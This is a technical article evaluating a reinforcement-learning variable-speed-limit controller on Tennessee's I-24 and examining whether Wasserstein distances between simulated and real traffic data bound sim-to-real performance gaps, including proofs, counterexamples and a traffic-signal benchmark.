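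Some evidence suggests that the policy coped with seasonal change. In the first seven weeks, the guards left 93.1% of decisions unchanged in the westbound peak and 86.6% in the eastbound peak, almost the same as over the full six months. The override rate therefore changed little between spring and late summer.

On the April morning that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the policy and its mask lowered the posted limits in orderly steps where free-flowing traffic met a queue. The guards overrode the policy within stop-and-go traffic and where traffic sped up again. The training simulator produced no stop-and-go waves, and this mismatch with the road may have caused some of the overrides. But matching a posted limit to rapidly changing speeds is hard for any controller, and the policy might have needed the same corrections in a simulator with waves.

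### Response to sudden congestion

To measure how quickly the signs reacted to crashes and other incidents, the team marked the start of each slowdown by hand on plots of the radar data. The learned controller responded in less than a minute on average, while the rule-based controller it replaced typically took 2.15 minutes. The abstract gives the reduction as 75%, which implies about 0.54 minutes for the learned controller. On a four-lane carriageway carrying 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour, about 200 vehicles pass a gantry in the 1.6 minutes saved.

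These delays start when a slowdown becomes visible on radar, which may be some time after the crash that caused it. Staff at the traffic management centre took much longer to record an incident, averaging over nine minutes for the 337 slowdowns that had a record. Some staff now treat an unexpected change in the signs as an alarm and check the nearby cameras.

### Warnings of slow traffic

Zhang and colleagues tested the warnings on a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. The test covered seven westbound gantries from 6 to 10 am on 15 weekdays in June 2024. The team used the camera data to reconstruct the speed in each lane every 4 seconds and every 0.02 miles. They then traced the paths that virtual vehicles would take at these speeds, starting one vehicle every 15 seconds in each lane.

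A virtual vehicle needed a warning if its speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries. The warning was correct if the first gantry showed 30 mph when the vehicle passed it. If a gantry showed 30 mph but the vehicle then stayed above 40 mph until the next one, the warning was false.

The learned controller gave a correct warning in 88.6% of the cases that needed one, against 74.4% for the rule-based controller. Only 1.6% of its warnings were false, against 1.7% for the rule-based controller, so it didn't achieve the higher rate by posting 30 mph indiscriminately.

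The rule-based controller ran in open loop during this test. Both controllers received the same radar readings at the same moments, so their outputs can be compared fairly. But the learned controller's signs influenced the traffic, so we don't know what traffic the rule-based controller's limits would have produced.

The scoring also suits the learned policy, because the policy's training reward favoured posting 30 mph in slow traffic. The older controller follows measured speeds, so it might show 40 mph ahead of traffic moving at 28 mph. The scoring counts that as a missed warning, even though the sign told drivers to slow down.

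Despite these limits, this is the best evidence that the policy works on the road. On real data, the policy gave better warnings than the system it replaced, even with the mismatch between simulated and real observations. The team published no equivalent score from the simulator, so the gap between simulated and real warning performance is unknown.

### The same policy with better sensors

The team then kept the policy fixed and varied the speed data, first for scoring the warnings and then for choosing the limits:

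| Speeds given to the policy | Speeds used for scoring | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radar (approximate method) | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Cameras, averaged over lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Cameras, separate for each lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The first two rows are for the same controller running on radar input, but its success rate is 98.0% in one and 88.6% in the other. This is probably because radar reports speeds averaged over 30 seconds, which hides short patches of slow traffic. When the controller misses a hidden patch, the radar data show no failure, and when it correctly warns of one, the warning looks false. An agency with only radar data would have believed that its signs missed 2% of the necessary warnings, when the true figure was closer to 11%.

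The second and third rows use the same scoring but different inputs to the policy. With camera speeds, the share of missed warnings fell from 11.4% to 6.0%, and the share of false warnings halved. Much of the controller's error therefore came from coarse speed data, and the team could reduce it without retraining the policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software that estimates finer speeds from the radar reports might bring some of the same gain, and would be easier to extend to other roads than hundreds of cameras.

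This comparison matters for interpreting the Wasserstein distance because the same policy performed differently on two sets of observations from the same mornings. The team didn't measure how far the camera-based observations were from the simulated ones. But the policy had trained on one-minute averages, so the finer camera data could well have been further from its training observations than the radar data were. In that case, performance would have improved while the mismatch grew.

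The gain from 88.6% to 94.0% may be somewhat overstated. The camera speeds were used both as the policy's input and to score its output, so any errors in them affected both. The limits were also calculated but not posted, so no driver reacted to them. The further gain from separate lane speeds would require different limits in different lanes, which the operating rules don't allow.

### Crashes in the first year

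Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with those in the year after. They counted the system as active during a crash if the nearest sign showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the year before, they ran the old radar data through the control algorithm to find out when the system would have been active.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
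|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| All | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

Secondary crashes are those that an earlier crash helped to cause, for example when a driver runs into the queue behind it.

The abstract of the 2025 paper claims a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. This presumably assumes that crashes with active signs would also have risen by 12% if the signs hadn't been there. They would then have reached 20.7 a month, and the actual 15.8 is about 24% lower. The total number of crashes didn't fall, but traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

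The assumption has some support. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), total crashes rose by about 19% on I-65 south of Nashville and 9% on I-40 east of the city over the same period. But the I-24 figures also have a less favourable explanation. The researchers took the signs' status from a calculation for the first year and from logs for the second. If the calculation classed slightly more moments as active than the logs did, some crashes would have moved from the first row of the table to the second without changing the total, which did stay the same.

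Chance could also account for much of the 14% fall in crashes, from 221 in one year to 190 in the next. If crashes occur independently, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Secondary crashes halved, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

Even if the signs prevented crashes, these figures can't show that the learned policy was responsible. It took control on 8 March 2024, so it ran the signs for only about 15 of the 52 weeks after the launch. Zhang and colleagues pooled the data from the rule-based and learned algorithms to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes the 14% reduction to the AI-based system, but that system followed fixed rules until March 2024.

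Variable speed limits on I-95 in Virginia also lowered the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22% and of rear-end crashes by 9%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). A 14% fall on I-24 would therefore not be unusual for variable speed limits, whichever algorithm set them.

### Results before and after the learned policy took over

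The Tennessee Department of Transportation reports results for three separate phases, and the learned policy controlled the signs only in the third. The report compares each phase with the average for the same months in two earlier years, all of them before the signs went live:

| | Signs first live, June–Sept 2023 | Rule-based decision support, Sept 2023–Feb 2024 | Learned policy, March–Dec 2024 |
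|---|---|---|---|
| Primary crashes | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) |
| Rear-end crashes | 198 to 164 (−17%) | 359 to 359 (0%) | 662 to 510 (−23%) |
| Serious-injury crashes | 6 to 4 | 14 to 17 | 27 to 30 |
| Estimated cost of crashes | −30% | −18% | +14% |
| Westbound travel time | +3% | +2% | +7% |

The fall in rear-end crashes is encouraging, because an early warning should prevent crashes of this kind. But the change in primary crashes went from −18% in the first phase to −1% in the second, before the learned policy had any control. The difference between the second and third phases is about as large, so it could have the same unknown causes. The report doesn't compare the separate phases with other roads.

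The $32 million increase in crash costs in the third phase isn't strong evidence against the policy either. The report attributes the increase mainly to serious injuries, but at its rate of about $1.25 million per serious injury, three more crashes with one such injury each would explain less than $4 million of it.

All these counts include only recorded crashes. Over about five months, the police-based database used for the phase results contained only 45% of the crashes that cameras detected on the four-mile stretch, and the traffic management centre's database contained 56%. The share of crashes that the centre recorded rose by 7% after the system started, so better recording may have hidden part of the improvement in Zhang and colleagues' figures.

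### An evaluation with comparison roads

Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used other freeways around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs. The two researchers, from the University of Tennessee, weren't part of the team that designed the controller. I-24 had 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14.0% fewer than the 1,314 their model predicted. Crashes with suspected minor injuries were 10.4% below the prediction, and those with possible injuries were 17.5% below.

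They also report an 18.1% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but their table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be an increase. An 18.1% reduction from 29.3 gives about 24, so the 34 is probably a misprint.

Secondary crashes fell by 18%, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, far less than the 50% in the 2025 paper. There were 78 in the first year after the signs and 96 in the second, which began in July 2024. The second-year count was almost as high as the 97 in the last year before the signs, though the learned policy controlled the signs for most or all of that second year. Traffic had grown in the meantime, but these figures are not evidence that the policy itself halved secondary crashes.

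Traffic also slowed. The typical delay per mile in the westbound peak rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes, while the eastbound delay rose only from 1.02 to 1.11. Westbound congestion now starts about 20 minutes earlier and, on one stretch, lasts about an hour longer. Gu and Han suggest that cautious sign settings contributed to the longer congestion.

The stronger growth of westbound traffic seems a likelier main cause of the increased delays than drivers' obedience to lower limits, because lane speeds agreed with the posted limits more often eastbound, where delays hardly grew. Speeds are an imperfect measure of obedience, though, since a driver stuck in a queue can't exceed the limit.

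The average westbound travel time in peak hours fell from 32.5 minutes in the first year with signs to 31.4 in the second. Gu and Han think drivers had become used to the signs. The learned policy had also replaced the rules in the meantime, and their evaluation doesn't separate the two effects.

### Distance and performance on the same day

Neither these evaluations nor the two I-24 papers pair each day's distance from the simulator with the controller's performance that day. The team probably has the data to do so. The share of decisions that the guards left unchanged in the westbound peak had a day-to-day standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the controller's logs contain the observations needed to compute each day's distance. With enough days, the team could check whether the guards intervened more often when traffic was less like the simulation.

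The comparison would have to be between days with similar congestion. Heavy congestion gives the guards more to correct and probably also changes the Wasserstein distance, so corrections and distance could rise together even if the mismatch between simulated and real observations had no effect on the policy.

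## What a distance can and cannot prove about performance

Even without paired measurements of distance and performance, engineers can sometimes prove that a small distance guarantees a small performance gap. These guarantees apply only to functions without jumps, and those about long-run performance require a different distance from the one measured on I-24.

### The guarantee behind the Wasserstein distance

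Suppose an engineer gives every speed reading a score that rises evenly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 70 mph and stays at 1 above that. If two readings differ by 1 mph, their scores differ by at most 1/70. The score's Lipschitz constant L is therefore 1/70 per mph. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the difference between two outputs to the difference between their inputs.

A transport plan turns this limit on single readings into a limit on averages. When the plan moves a share $P_{ij}$ from $x_i$ to $y_j$, the average score changes by at most $L\,P_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)$. Adding up all the moves of the cheapest plan gives

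$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f]\,\right| \;\le\; L \cdot W_1$$

for every function f with Lipschitz constant L. The earlier example had simulated speeds of 30, 50, 68 and 70 mph, real speeds of 20, 45, 60 and 71 mph, and a W1 of 6 mph. The average scores can therefore differ by at most 6/70, or 0.086. They are 0.779 and 0.696, so the actual difference is 0.082.

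Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality adds that no smaller limit would hold for every such function:

$$W_1 = \max_{f:\,L \le 1} \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f]\,\right|$$

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance by this formula. For the eight speeds, the function that reaches the maximum equals the speed up to 70 mph and then falls by 1 for each further mile per hour. Its averages are 54.5 and 48.5, a difference of 6.

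The guarantee is weak for functions that are steep in some places and flat in others, because L depends only on the steepest place. A vehicle at v mph takes 1,800/v seconds to cover the half mile between two gantries. A change of 1 mph changes this time by about 4.5 seconds at 20 mph, but by less than 0.4 seconds at 70 mph. In the example, the guarantee is therefore only that the average times differ by at most 27 seconds, while the true difference is about 9. If speeds can come arbitrarily close to zero, the travel time has no Lipschitz constant.

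### Policies that jump

A policy might post 60 mph if the sensor reads 65 mph or less, and 70 mph otherwise. Readings of 64.9 and 65.1 mph are 0.2 mph apart but lead to limits 10 mph apart, so the policy magnifies the difference 50 times. For readings of 64.999 and 65.001 mph, the factor is 5,000. The factor grows without bound as readings on opposite sides of 65 mph get closer, so no finite L exists. If every simulated reading were 64.9 mph and every real one 65.1 mph, W1 would be only 0.2 mph, but every sign would show 60 mph in simulation and 70 mph on the real road.

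The policy on I-24 is partly smooth, because the probabilities its network assigns to the five speed limits normally change gradually with the observation. Liotet and colleagues call a policy Lipschitz if the W1 distance between its action distributions in two states is at most a constant times the distance between the states. A controller that drew its limits at random from the network's probabilities could meet this definition, though perhaps with a very large constant, but one that always posted the most probable limit would not, because its output would jump wherever the most probable limit changed.

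The rules around the network are discontinuous in any case. The speed-matching guard can set a limit of 50 mph for a reading of 49.9 mph and a limit of 60 mph for a reading of 50.1 mph. The training reward is also discontinuous. When a sign shows 40 mph, the adaptability penalty takes 2 points off the total reward at 35 mph and nothing at 35.1 mph.

A threshold does less harm if few readings are near it. Suppose the simulated speeds have a density of at most c, meaning that a narrow band of speeds contains at most c times its width of all readings. An engineer can then replace the jump with a steep ramp, apply the guarantee to the ramp, and add the share of readings that the ramp treats wrongly. With the best choice of ramp, the shares of readings above the threshold differ by at most

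$$\sqrt{2\,c\,W_1}$$

With a density of 5% per mph and a W1 of 0.2 mph, this is 14%. With a W1 of 3 mph, it is 55%, which is too high to be of much use.

### From one step to long-run value

Performance also depends on how errors build up over many steps. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use the errors in single steps to derive a limit on the performance gap. The derivation compares one policy in two environments that have the same reward function and starting states but different transition dynamics.

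1. Let $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ be the value of state s in the simulator, meaning the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. It equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_{\text{sim}}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\Big]$$

The same equation holds for the road, with $V_{\text{real}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$.

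2. Subtract one equation from the other. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\varepsilon(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_{\text{real}}}\big[V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\Big]$$

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_{\text{real}}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_{\text{sim}}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]$$

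3. The error ε compares the averages of one function, $V_{\text{sim}}$, under two distributions of the next state. If $V_{\text{sim}}$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, duality gives

$$|\varepsilon(s,a)| \le L_V\, W_1\big(T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

4. The last term in step 2 is the same difference in value, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns the total difference into a sum of single-step errors along real traffic, in which the error at step t has the weight $\gamma^{t+1}$.

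5. The factors $\gamma^t$ add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying them by 1−γ gives weights that add up to 1, so they define an average over the states and actions that the policy meets on the road. With this normalised average, written $d_{\text{real}}$, the result is

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,L_V}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{real}}}\Big[W_1\big(T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

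With the I-24 policy's discount factor of 0.99, the fraction γ/(1−γ) is 99, so a small error at every step can have a large effect on the total.

An older result, the simulation lemma, does without a smooth value function. It uses the total variation distance τ between the next-state distributions, so it also covers policies that jump. For rewards between 0 and 1, it limits the performance gap to γτ/(1−γ)². If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step and γ is 0.99, this limit is 99, although the largest possible total reward is only 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to double counting, because the old proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% at every step until the misplaced shares add up to more than the whole. They replace the limit with

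$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}$$

which is about 50 in this case. No lower limit is possible. If simulated traffic flows freely forever, while real traffic has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good, the gap is exactly that large. But total variation still ignores how far off each prediction is.

A small gap alone doesn't make a policy good, but a limit on the gap that holds for every policy also limits how far the simulator's best policy can fall short on the road. If no policy's total reward differs by more than δ between simulator and road, the simulator's best policy earns at most 2δ less on the road than the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr explain that the simulated reward can be δ too high for the first policy and δ too low for the second. The bound applies to a trained policy only if training found the simulator's best policy.

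### How steep the value function can be

The Wasserstein limit is useful only if someone knows $L_V$. Liotet and colleagues quote a formula for a closely related constant, that of the value of taking a given action in a given state:

$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma\,L_P\,(1+L_\pi)}$$

Here $L_r$, $L_P$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the transition dynamics and the policy. The formula holds only when $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1.

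Suppose a policy raises the speed limit from 60 to 70 mph gradually, over a 2.5 mph change in traffic speed, instead of in one jump. If traffic speeds are scaled by a range of 80 mph and speed limits by their range of 30 to 70 mph, the limit changes by 0.25 while the traffic speed changes by 0.031, so $L_\pi$ is 8. The formula then requires $L_P$ to be below 0.11, which means any difference between two traffic states would have to shrink by almost 90% within one decision step. Freeway traffic changes far less than that in 30 seconds, and close to capacity, one of two nearly identical states may lead to free flow and the other to a jam.

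The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the value function may be smooth even where the formula fails. The formula is also pessimistic for a road where few drivers obey the signs, because it assumes that traffic is as sensitive to the posted limit as to its present state. But nobody has published a value of $L_V$ for I-24, and the jumps in the reward make it doubtful that a useful one exists.

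### Recent versions of the bound

Dann and colleagues study simulators that a program learns from real data. They want a limit that holds for every policy of interest, including policies that seek out the simulator's mistakes. The data come from other policies, so they introduce a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy of interest visits a state and action more than the data do:

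$$\max_{\pi}\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \gamma\,L_V\,\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[W_1(T_{\text{real}},T_{\text{sim}})\big]$$

The guarantee has no separate factor of 1/(1−γ) because κ already includes it. Dann and colleagues don't normalise the policy's visits, which add up to 1/(1−γ), so κ is at least 100 when γ is 0.99. If some policy reaches a state that isn't in the data, κ is infinite and the guarantee is void.

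*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses safety. It trains robots in many randomly varied simulators and aims to keep the real cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. Its lemma shows that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times a normalised average of W1. Here $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the long-run cost, and the average is over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. A team can generate these states before deployment, but it still needs to know what the real system would do next in each of them.

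Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, train humanoid robots in several simulators at once. Their limit on the performance gap uses the largest W1 at any state and action instead of an average. From it they conclude that a mixture of simulators has no larger gap than the best single simulator.

An example by As and colleagues shows how much these differences matter. After one decision at the start, a system enters and stays in either a harmless state or one that costs 1 at every later step. Suppose the chosen action leads to the costly state with probability 51% in the simulator and 52% in reality. The two end states are a distance of 1 apart, so W1 is 0.01 at the first step and zero afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected total cost is 99 × 0.51 = 50.49 in the simulator and 99 × 0.52 = 51.48 in reality. A policy that just meets a budget of 50.49 in the simulator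 therefore exceeds it in reality.

The costly state has a long-run cost of 100 and the harmless one of 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 100. In the normalised average, the first step has a weight of only 0.01, and As and colleagues' formula gives 99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.99, exactly the true difference. The largest W1 gives 99 × 100 × 0.01 = 99, which is no better than knowing nothing. The reward in the example equals the cost, so all three formulas apply:

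| | Dann and colleagues | As and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 between next-state distributions | Average over the data, times κ | Average over the policy's simulated states | Largest at any state and action |
| Function that must be smooth | Value in the simulator | Long-run cost in reality | Value in reality |
| Conclusion | Limit on the gap for all policies of interest | Limit on the real cost | A mixture is at least as good as any single simulator |
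| Limit in the example (true difference 0.99) | About 102, if the data cover all states and actions equally | 0.99 | 99 |

The limit alone is not enough to support Lei and colleagues' conclusion. They also assume that some mixture is strictly closer to reality than every single simulator, that the mixture has the best possible weights, and that the limit is tight, meaning that some policy's gap nearly reaches it. The limit is often not tight. Dann and colleagues describe a simulator that leaves out a television showing static in the background. This simulator is at a positive distance from reality, yet every policy has the same value in both. Mixing it with a second simulator could bring the static closer to reality but add an error that affects policies' values, so the mixture would be closer to reality but have a larger gap. The theorem also allows the simulator to change at every step,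 whereas in the training system each parallel environment appears to stay in one simulator.

Nobody knows W1 or the Lipschitz constant before deployment, so As and colleagues instead measure how much the next-state predictions of randomly varied simulators differ, and add this to the cost during training. They prove that this is safe if, among other conditions, reality is close to the mixture of the simulators. This condition is hard to check for a road. The I-24 training simulator generated no stop-and-go waves, and if every varied version had also left them out, matching predictions would not have been evidence that the predictions were right.

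### Pooled observations are not transitions

All of these results use the distribution of the next state, given the present state and action. Zhang and colleagues compared pooled observations instead. They drew the observations at random, which discarded their order, and a gantry's observation doesn't include the limit that the gantry itself posts. The heatmap data therefore can't show what followed a given observation and action.

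An observation also covers only a small part of the state. A traffic wave one mile downstream may determine a gantry's next readings without affecting its present ones. In the derivation, the policy acts on the true state, but on the road it acts on sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could change its actions even if the simulated transition dynamics were perfect.

By duality, the pooled distance limits how much the average of any smooth function of the observation can differ between the simulator and the road, whatever the dynamics. If the pooled distance is 0.12 and speeds are scaled by a range of 80 mph, the average measured speeds differ by at most 9.6 mph. However, a team that has the real observations can calculate the average speed directly. The limit does not apply to whether a warning was correct, which is not a function of the observation because it depends on the traffic that drivers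 meet after passing the sign.

### Counterexamples

Suppose traffic on two roads is either free or congested, and switches between the two states with a probability of 0.05 at each step on the first road and 0.5 on the second. Both roads are congested half of the time, so their pooled observations have the same distribution and the W1 between them is zero. But a spell of congestion lasts 20 steps on average on the first road and two on the second, which is ten minutes and one minute if each step takes 30 seconds.

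Suppose a controller sets each sign according to the last reading. A driver at 60 mph takes 30 seconds to reach the next gantry, so the sign should match the traffic one step later. The sign is wrong 5% of the time on the first road and 50% of the time on the second, which is no better than chance. If the reading is already two steps old when the sign changes, the error rate on the first road rises to 13.6%.

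The distance between the transition dynamics does show the difference. After a free reading, the next one is also free with a probability of 95% on the first road and 50% on the second, so W1 between the two next-state distributions is 0.45. Liotet and colleagues use a related quantity in their work on delayed observations, an upper bound on the average distance the state moves in one step. This bound is 0.05 on the first road and 0.5 on the second.

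A positive distance may also have no effect on what the policy does, as in the free-flow example in the first section. If traffic moves at 66 mph in the simulator and 69 mph on the road, W1 is 0.0375 after dividing by the 80 mph range, but a policy that posts 70 mph at any reading above 65 acts identically in both. The simulator with the smaller distance can even be the worse choice. If real traffic moves at 66 mph, a simulator at 64 mph is closer than one at 69 mph, but the policy posts 60 in the closer simulator and 70 both in the other one and on the road.

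Rare failures, like the earlier fault that produced readings of 0 mph, add little to the distance. With five inputs scaled from 0 to 1, no two observations are more than √5, or about 2.24, apart. An event that makes up 0.1% of the real observations and never occurs in the simulator therefore adds at most

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.0022$$

to W1. This is about as much as an error of 0.18 mph in every reading of one speed. Yet 0.1% of the westbound gantries' daily decisions is about 98. If the event led the policy to show 70 mph above a standing queue, drivers would pass 98 such decisions every day. A random sample of 1,000 observations has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

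A rare event may also become common once the policy changes. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. If a traffic condition occurred in 0.1% of decisions under the old controller and occurs in 10% under the new one, a distance measured under the old controller gives simulator errors in that condition a hundredth of the weight they should have.

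### Distances that keep order, actions and consequences

A defender of the Wasserstein distance can reply that these examples show only that engineers compared the wrong objects. Comparing pairs of successive readings would distinguish the two roads. On the first road, 5% of pairs contain a switch, and on the second, 50% do. Turning one distribution of pairs into the other means moving 45% of the pairs by a distance of 1, so W1 rises from zero to 0.45.

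Comparing longer sequences of observations reveals more about performance. Dann and colleagues note that if the distributions of whole trajectories match, every reward that depends on the trajectory also has the same distribution, but they consider this infeasible for large or continuous state spaces. One observation of a gantry contains 5 numbers, three successive observations contain 15, and capturing waves that pass every ten minutes would require about 20 observations, or 100 numbers. At the worst-case rate for evenly spread data, halving the sampling error would take 32 times as much data for one observation and about 33,000 times as much for three. Successive readings are closely related, so the true requirement is probably much lower, but it still grows with the length of the sequence.

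Comparing triples of observation, action and next observation is closer to what the bounds use, and needs only 11 numbers for each gantry. But a pooled distance between triples depends on both how often each situation occurs and what follows it. Heavier demand would increase the distance even if the simulator predicted every next step correctly. To separate the two effects, engineers have to compare what follows the same observation and action. With continuous readings, the same combination almost never occurs twice, so they must group similar situations or fit a model, and both add errors.

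Real data also cover only the actions the controller takes. The action mask keeps the policy from posting 70 mph just upstream of a 30 mph sign, so records from I-24 contain almost no information on how drivers would respond to that combination, which the policy could try freely in training. Dann and colleagues point out more generally that matching one policy's trajectories doesn't recover the dynamics in states it rarely or never visits.

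Engineers can also build the policy into the ground distance. For a policy that chooses limits between 30 and 70 mph, one possibility is

$$d'(o,o') = d(o,o') + \frac{|\pi(o)-\pi(o')|}{40}$$

Readings of 64.9 and 65.1 mph are then 0.2525 apart instead of 0.0025, because the policy's limit changes between them. Readings of 66 and 69 mph remain 0.0375 apart. Under this distance, even a policy whose limit jumps has a Lipschitz constant, so average posted limits differ by at most 40 mph times W1. But like any weighting based on the policy, this distance changes with every new policy, so it can't rank simulators before training.

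Rare failures still add little after this change, at most 0.0032 instead of 0.0022. To give them more influence, engineers would also have to weight observations by their consequences. Dann and colleagues similarly recommend averaging single-step errors, with more weight on the states that relevant policies visit and on errors that affect value. But if one observation in 1,000 carries most of the weight, a sample of 1,000 may contain none, one or three such observations, and the distance varies with that number. Collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 independent observations, and even then their frequency is uncertain by about 10%.

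Dann and colleagues would collect such data deliberately by training a second policy whose reward at each step is the simulator's error, measured as the W1 distance between the real and simulated next states. This policy learns to visit the situations that the simulator predicts worst, and the new data then improve the simulator. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the method assumes the team can choose what to sample in the real environment. On a freeway, that would mean posting speed limits to create traffic that the simulator predicts poorly.

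## Experiments that create or reduce the gap on purpose

Engineers can't post arbitrary speed limits on a freeway to learn how traffic reacts. Researchers have therefore created gaps between two simulators, where mistakes do no harm, and reduced real gaps with physical robots, which can repeat a task dozens of times.

In *MARVEL*, the I-24 team trained its policy with 5% of drivers obeying the signs and tested it with half or all of them obeying. This experiment changed only how traffic responds to a posted speed limit. *Sim2Signal*, the 2026 benchmark for learned traffic signals by Al Rafi and colleagues, also varies the sensors, delays and goals.

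### A second simulator in place of the road

In the benchmark, a policy trains in the simulator CityFlow and then controls traffic in SUMO, which plays the role of the real world. There are ten road networks with between one and 16 signals, based on five places in the United States, Germany and China. Before adding any fault, the team adjusted the vehicles until a policy achieved nearly the same average travel time in both simulators. The remaining differences have a median of 9 seconds and a maximum of 19. The researchers then changed one part of the "real" environment at a time:

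| Gap | What changes after training | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, failed detectors, short detection zones, or all three | 16 |
| Action | Signal changes take effect late, or rules block some of them | 9 |
| Transition | Vehicles accelerate, brake and follow differently, as in rain or snow | 4 |
| Reward | The agency's goals differ from the training reward | 4 |

The benchmark covers two learned controllers. DQN estimates the long-run reward of each available action and chooses the one with the highest estimate. PressLight is based on the difference between the queues upstream and downstream of a junction. The benchmark also includes 18 methods for reducing the losses, and comprises 3,760 runs in total.

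Other teams connect learned controllers to commercial signal hardware or build detailed models of a single site. Al Rafi and colleagues point out that these teams test the whole system at once, which makes it hard to tell which correction helped. Their benchmark avoids this problem, but its "real" world has the same streets and demand as the training simulator. Every result also comes from a single random seed, so small differences between individual runs mean little.

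### What each sensor fault costs

Field data give some support for the benchmark's failure rates of 5% to 70%. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, in which a quarter of the detectors sent no data and the others lost an average of 29% of their readings.

The appendix lists the increase in average travel time for every network and setting. The table below gives medians for DQN without a remedy, each over 40 cases (ten networks at four levels of severity). The last column compares DQN with a timer that changes phase every 30 seconds and reads no detectors.

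| Sensor fault | Median increase in travel time | Cases in which DQN still beat the timer |
|---|---|---|
| Failed detectors | 69 s | 21 of 40 |
| Noisy readings | 102 s | 22 of 40 |
| All three faults together | 252 s | 11 of 40 |
| Short detection zones | 322 s | 14 of 40 |

DQN beat the timer on all ten networks when all sensors worked, but in only 68 of 160 cases with a sensor fault. This comparison probably matters more to an agency than the size of the loss, because the agency could switch to the timer.

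The results vary very widely around the medians. With a 100-metre detection zone, travel time rose by 6 seconds at the junction Ingolstadt 1 and by 2,216 seconds at Bullhead 1, where only 81 vehicles got through in an hour instead of about 1,370. The largest losses tended to occur on congested networks, where a few bad decisions can start a queue that the controller never clears.

### Lost time without a matching distance

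Al Rafi and colleagues measure severity as lost performance and don't compute a Wasserstein distance, but their appendix allows a rough estimate of it for one reading, queue length.

The recorded queues evidently come from the corrupted detectors. With the strongest noise, the average recorded queue at Ingolstadt 1 is 81 vehicles. But 1,704 vehicles passed through in an hour and took 42 seconds each on average, so the average number present was only 1,704 × 42/3,600 ≈ 20.

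For two sets of readings with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, none of them negative, the distance satisfies

$$|\bar x - \bar y| \;\le\; W_1 \;\le\; \bar x + \bar y$$

The lower limit holds because the average can't change by more than the average distance moved. The upper limit is the cost of moving every reading down to zero and then up to its new value. Applied to DQN on two of the networks, these limits give:

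| | Average recorded queue | Distance between the readings | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt 1, noise raised from 3 to 20 | 14 to 81 vehicles | At least 67 vehicles | 40 to 42 s |
| Hangzhou 4×4, failure probability raised from 5% to 70% | 5 to 2 vehicles | At most about 7 vehicles | 398 to 983 s |

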